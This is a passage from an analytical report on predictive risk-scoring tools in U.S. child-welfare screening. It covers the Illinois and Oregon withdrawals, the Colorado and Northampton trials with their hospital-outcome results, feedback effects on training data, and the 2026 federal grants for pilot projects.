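There are two reasons to be cautious about the result. The researchers judged workers against the model's corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. Some corrected scores may also include information from after the call, because people's roles in a case can change. For example, an investigation might identify a different perpetrator and so raise the recalculated score of a family that the worker had screened in. The researchers think such changes had less effect than the false zeros, but the changes could make the workers look better at spotting errors than they were.

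The study is still good evidence that experienced workers can compensate for some bad inputs, but it gives no reason to expect the same from a system that acts on scores automatically.

### Why Illinois and Oregon stopped

In December 2017, Illinois stopped using Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, a model meant to identify children at high risk of death or serious injury. Beverly Walker, the director of the state's child-welfare agency, told the Chicago Tribune that the model "didn't seem to be predicting much". The newspaper reported that the model had given more than 4,100 children a 90 percent or greater chance of death or injury, but had provided little warning before several children died.

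If those estimates had been right, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered the kind of injury the model was meant to predict. Errors in the state's records may have contributed, but estimates this high for such a rare outcome indicate that the model was badly calibrated. A ranking of the same children might have been more useful than the percentages, but caseworkers who receive thousands of warnings of near-certain harm have no practical way to decide which to follow up first.

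Oregon dropped its screening algorithm for a different reason. The Associated Press reported that hotline workers stopped using it at the end of June 2022 because officials wanted to reduce disparities in which families the agency investigated. The state planned to replace it with a Structured Decision Making form. *Better Together* cites Oregon as an example of how concern about embedded bias has slowed the spread of these tools. The decision shows what worried officials but does not measure the tool's effects, and a form completed by caseworkers can also be biased.

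In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that civil-rights lawyers at the Justice Department were examining whether Allegheny's tool discriminated against people with disabilities. The lawyers had heard concerns about families with mental-health problems, among others. This was a legal question about which records an agency should use, so more accurate data would not have answered it.

### The trial in Colorado

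A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills therefore ran a randomised trial for their paper *Better Together* in Larimer County, Colorado, from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. A computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups when the household first appeared, and kept it in that group if someone reported it again. Only for households in one group could the team see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal within two years.

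The score summarised the family's past records but not the new allegation. Team members could already look up nearly all the information it used. They did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, so their main results do not depend on later decisions by the child-welfare agency. They started counting 30 days after the first report, because an investigation can lead to a medical visit. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

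| Hospital visits or admissions | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |

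All six measures fell, although none of the changes was statistically significant by the usual standard. A harm index combining all six was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with the tool (*p* = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not.

The 21 percent fall in injuries is equivalent to about 34 fewer admissions per 1,000 children. The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a 43 percent fall to a 2 percent rise, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

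Access to the tool reduced the share of children with the most serious hospital histories (the worst 1 percent of the index) by 60 percent, from 1.5 percent to about 0.6 percent. If the two groups were the same size, that is roughly 35 children in the group without the tool and 14 in the group with it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance; they had chosen the six hospital measures but not how to combine them.

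Other checks support the main finding. For 11 percent of the children in the tool group, workers tried to see the score but the system was temporarily unavailable. Those children did about as well as children in the group without the tool. The tool also had no significant effect on less urgent hospital visits, which suggests that families had not become less willing to seek care.

New reports and removals did not change significantly in the trial. The trial was too small to provide much evidence about removals, with only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent change. New reports fell by 5 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Evaluators who relied on new reports, as many do, might have concluded that the tool made no difference.

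The results on race are promising but uncertain, because the trial included only 170 Black children. Without the tool, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were about the same. Differences in harm between disadvantaged groups and other children also appeared to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result because the researchers had misused a statistical command.

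### The trial in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial of a tool used at a later stage, when supervisors in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, decide which cases need closer attention. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors in the treatment group received a risk score alongside the usual case records.

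The results differed from Colorado's. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. Agencies received fewer later reports about the children in the treatment group. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

Baron told StateScoop, in *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, that the fall in new reports indicated that children were safer. That is plausible, because extra services could have helped families, but extra removals could also have reduced reports because children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom people might report. Hospital records like those in Colorado would help to distinguish improved safety from a change in who could be reported.

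The Northampton result also matters for the data used to train later models. According to Baron, a high score means that the model predicts the child is very likely to be removed within two years. If the agency would have removed 30 of the 100 highest-scoring children without the tool but removes 40 with it, a model retrained on the new records would estimate their risk at 40 percent. That estimate would match the records, but part of the increase would come from the earlier model's influence on supervisors.

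### How flawed records can still help

Faults in the records limit what a score can show about a child. The score could still improve decisions, because without it a worker would rely on a few minutes' reading of the same flawed records.

An invented example shows how an imperfect score can add to what workers learn from calls. An agency receives 1,000 reports, 200 of which concern a child in serious danger, and has time to investigate 300. Workers relying on the calls alone pick 300 reports that include 120 of the children in danger. A score based on past records flags only half of the children in danger and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others.

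| How the agency chooses 300 reports | Children in danger it reaches |
|---|---|
| Workers' judgement of the call | 120 |
| Flagged reports, then others at random | 115 |
| Flagged reports, then those that worried workers | 132 |

The score alone does worse than the workers alone, but using both does better than using either because the example assumes that the score and the workers make unrelated mistakes. If the score identified only children whom workers had already chosen, it could not raise the total above 120. This could happen if the families missing from the records are also the ones callers don't report.

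The workers in Colorado shifted investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm instead of simply following this rule. They did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Their discussion notes suggest a reason for the shift, since teams with the tool wrote more about family structure and about what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history, which left them more time to consider the new allegation.

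This also explains why a high score need not lead to an investigation. In the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children, so investigating them again might achieve little. In the researchers' simulations, workers with the tool did better than a rule that sent investigators to the children with the highest scores.

The trial therefore supports giving the score to a team that has other information and is free to disagree with the score. It is not evidence that the underlying records are accurate or that an agency could safely use the score alone.

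### What the trials leave untested

Neither trial compared a model trained on corrected records with one trained on the original records, so the trials cannot show how much correcting the data would improve the tools, or how bad the data would have to be before a tool became harmful. The fault in Allegheny is the closest to a test of bad inputs, but it lasted for a limited time and occurred in an agency with unusually good access to other records.

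It is also unclear how long the benefits last. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 to compare morning and afternoon meetings in a large western county, where the computer system could display a risk score only in the morning meetings. Access to the score led teams to screen in fewer low-risk reports and to choose the less intrusive type of response more often. The effects were small, did not extend to higher-risk reports, and faded over time.

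This was not a randomised trial, so morning and afternoon meetings could have differed in other ways. But the fading suggests that workers may lose interest in a score once it is no longer new. The Colorado trial tracked reports on children for at most 17 months and later hospital visits for a few months, which is not long enough to rule this out.

Results may also vary between places. Larimer is richer than the average American county, and 92 percent of its population is white. Its agency already used team meetings and investigated only 30 percent of reports. An agency where one overloaded worker makes each decision might use the same score differently. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a study of several counties in one state, where tools used during investigations increased scrutiny of poorer families in some counties and reduced disparities in others.

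The developers of these tools have close links to much of the research. Vaithianathan's centre built the Colorado model and supplied the scores for the trial, although Grimon and Mills work elsewhere and registered their plans in advance. Vaithianathan also co-wrote the study of morning and afternoon meetings, which reported disappointing results. Independent trials in more places would still make the evidence much stronger.

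### The federal push

Federal officials have moved quickly despite the small number of trials. On November 13, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14359, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the health secretary 180 days to promote newer information systems, publish child-welfare data sooner and cut costly reporting requirements that add little. It also called for more use of predictive analytics and artificial intelligence to recruit and keep foster carers, match them with children and direct federal money. The passage on predictive analytics does not mention scoring hotline calls.

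ACF held a roundtable in December 2025 with representatives of 21 state and local agencies. According to StateScoop, only four of the states represented (California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania) had counties using predictive risk models. Oregon withdrew its tool in 2022, so its listing may refer to a different one.

After the roundtable, ACF published an issue brief on March 5, 2026, recommending predictive models for hotline screening, supervision of investigations and several other tasks. The brief cites randomised trials and other studies as evidence that the tools could improve safety, save workers' time, reduce disparities and make decisions easier to review. A later press release dates both the roundtable and the brief a year too early.

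The evidence for these claims is uneven. The Colorado trial supports the claim about safety, and its results on disparities are encouraging but imprecise. It found no significant change in how long teams discussed each case. A separate trial of a similar tool found a small reduction in discussion time, but disruption from COVID-19 prevented researchers from measuring the tool's effects on children. An agency that adopts a model saves time on forms only if it also stops using the forms.

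### Ten grants and their terms

On May 28, 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) announced $6 million for pilot projects in predictive analytics. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* lists the recipients as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. ACF received 21 applications. Each project gets roughly $200,000 a year for three years, starting September 30, 2026.

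The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) required applicants to explain how they would "ensure and enhance data quality" when combining records from different systems. They also had to describe how they would monitor the model, adjust its weights over time, set the thresholds for high risk and let workers override it. Every project must include an evaluation.

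These requirements are sensible, especially the continuous monitoring, which might have caught Allegheny's false zeros sooner. But the project requirements set no limit on errors or missing data, and they do not require agencies to compare a sample of records with case files, as federal reviewers once did for AFCARS. An agency can therefore promise to improve its data without first finding out how accurate they are. The requirements also do not include a randomised trial or an outcome from outside the agency, such as hospital visits, so a project could meet them by showing that its model accurately predicts the agency's own decisions.

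The grant terms could also complicate research on bias. Applicants had to describe their experience of reducing bias in predictive analytics, but grantees cannot spend the money on "DEI- or DEIA-related research" (diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility). A state that wants to compare its model's errors by race will need to find out whether that restriction applies.

The recipients have quite different plans. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026) describes a statewide system to help with decisions from early prevention to reunification. Nebraska intends to build and maintain the system without an outside vendor, which should make it easier for staff to inspect the model and correct problems in the data.

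Indiana is working on a tool to match foster children with families. Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026), a local report from December 1, describes a shortage of foster homes so severe that 228 children stayed in agency offices for more than 23 hours in 2025. The tool would look for patterns in past placements that succeeded, and staff could override its suggestions, but better matching cannot create more foster homes. Selective labels are a problem here too, because Indiana's records show how a child did with the family that caseworkers chose, but not how the child would have done with another. If caseworkers rarely placed teenagers with first-time foster parents, the model would have little basis for predicting whether such placements work.

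Idaho went ahead separately, and in December 2025 it was preparing a pilot for January and planning a statewide launch for March. One part of the system gives hotline workers a risk score, and another shows supervisors scores and case histories. A third maps family relationships, which could help workers find a family's earlier reports even without a prediction. Lance McCleve, an official at the state's health department, told StateScoop that Idaho hoped to direct more families to prevention services and reduce repeated reports.

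### Clean data or connected data

Erin Dalton, director of Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, told StateScoop that in her experience the ability to share data between agencies matters more than the quality of the data. Many agencies hesitate because they think their data are too poor. Dalton acknowledged that the county's data contain biases, but said the tools still helped workers make less biased decisions than they would by instinct or with older risk forms.

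The trials support part of her argument, that an agency can benefit from a model without perfect records. It may never have such records. But extensive data sharing is not essential. Colorado's model relied mainly on child-welfare history, with only limited data from other social services, and still had an AUC of 0.76. Extensive sharing also did not prevent false zeros in Allegheny.

How much accuracy matters depends on the data field and the error, so an agency could learn more by checking the inputs that most affect its scores than by trying to clean its whole database.

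### The objections

Supporters of the tools often cite the deaths of children. FREOPP (2026), a think tank, argues that reviews of such cases far too often find earlier reports and other warning signs that nobody had considered together. This is a good argument for giving workers a quick summary of a family's history, but a weaker one for the claim that the deaths were predictable, because the reviews leave out the many families with similar histories whose children survive.

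The advocacy group NCCPR (2019) endorses the description of predictive risk models as "poverty profiling" and objects to their many false alarms. A United Nations report published in February 2025 criticised the use of data and surveillance to identify families for investigation, arguing that it can disproportionately affect poor and minority families.

The Colorado results address some of these concerns. The tool did not increase the total number of investigations, and the estimated reduction in harm was larger for children whose families received food assistance than for other children. But the researchers did not ask parents about their experience, and hospital records cannot measure the distress of an investigation or how avoiding public services for fear of leaving a record affects a family.

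The Northampton results are harder to judge because access to the score led to more removals. Whether people see that as an improvement or as more harm depends on whether they think the agency had been leaving children in danger or already removing too many. To settle this, researchers would need to follow the additional children removed because of the score and see whether they fared better than similar children who stayed at home.
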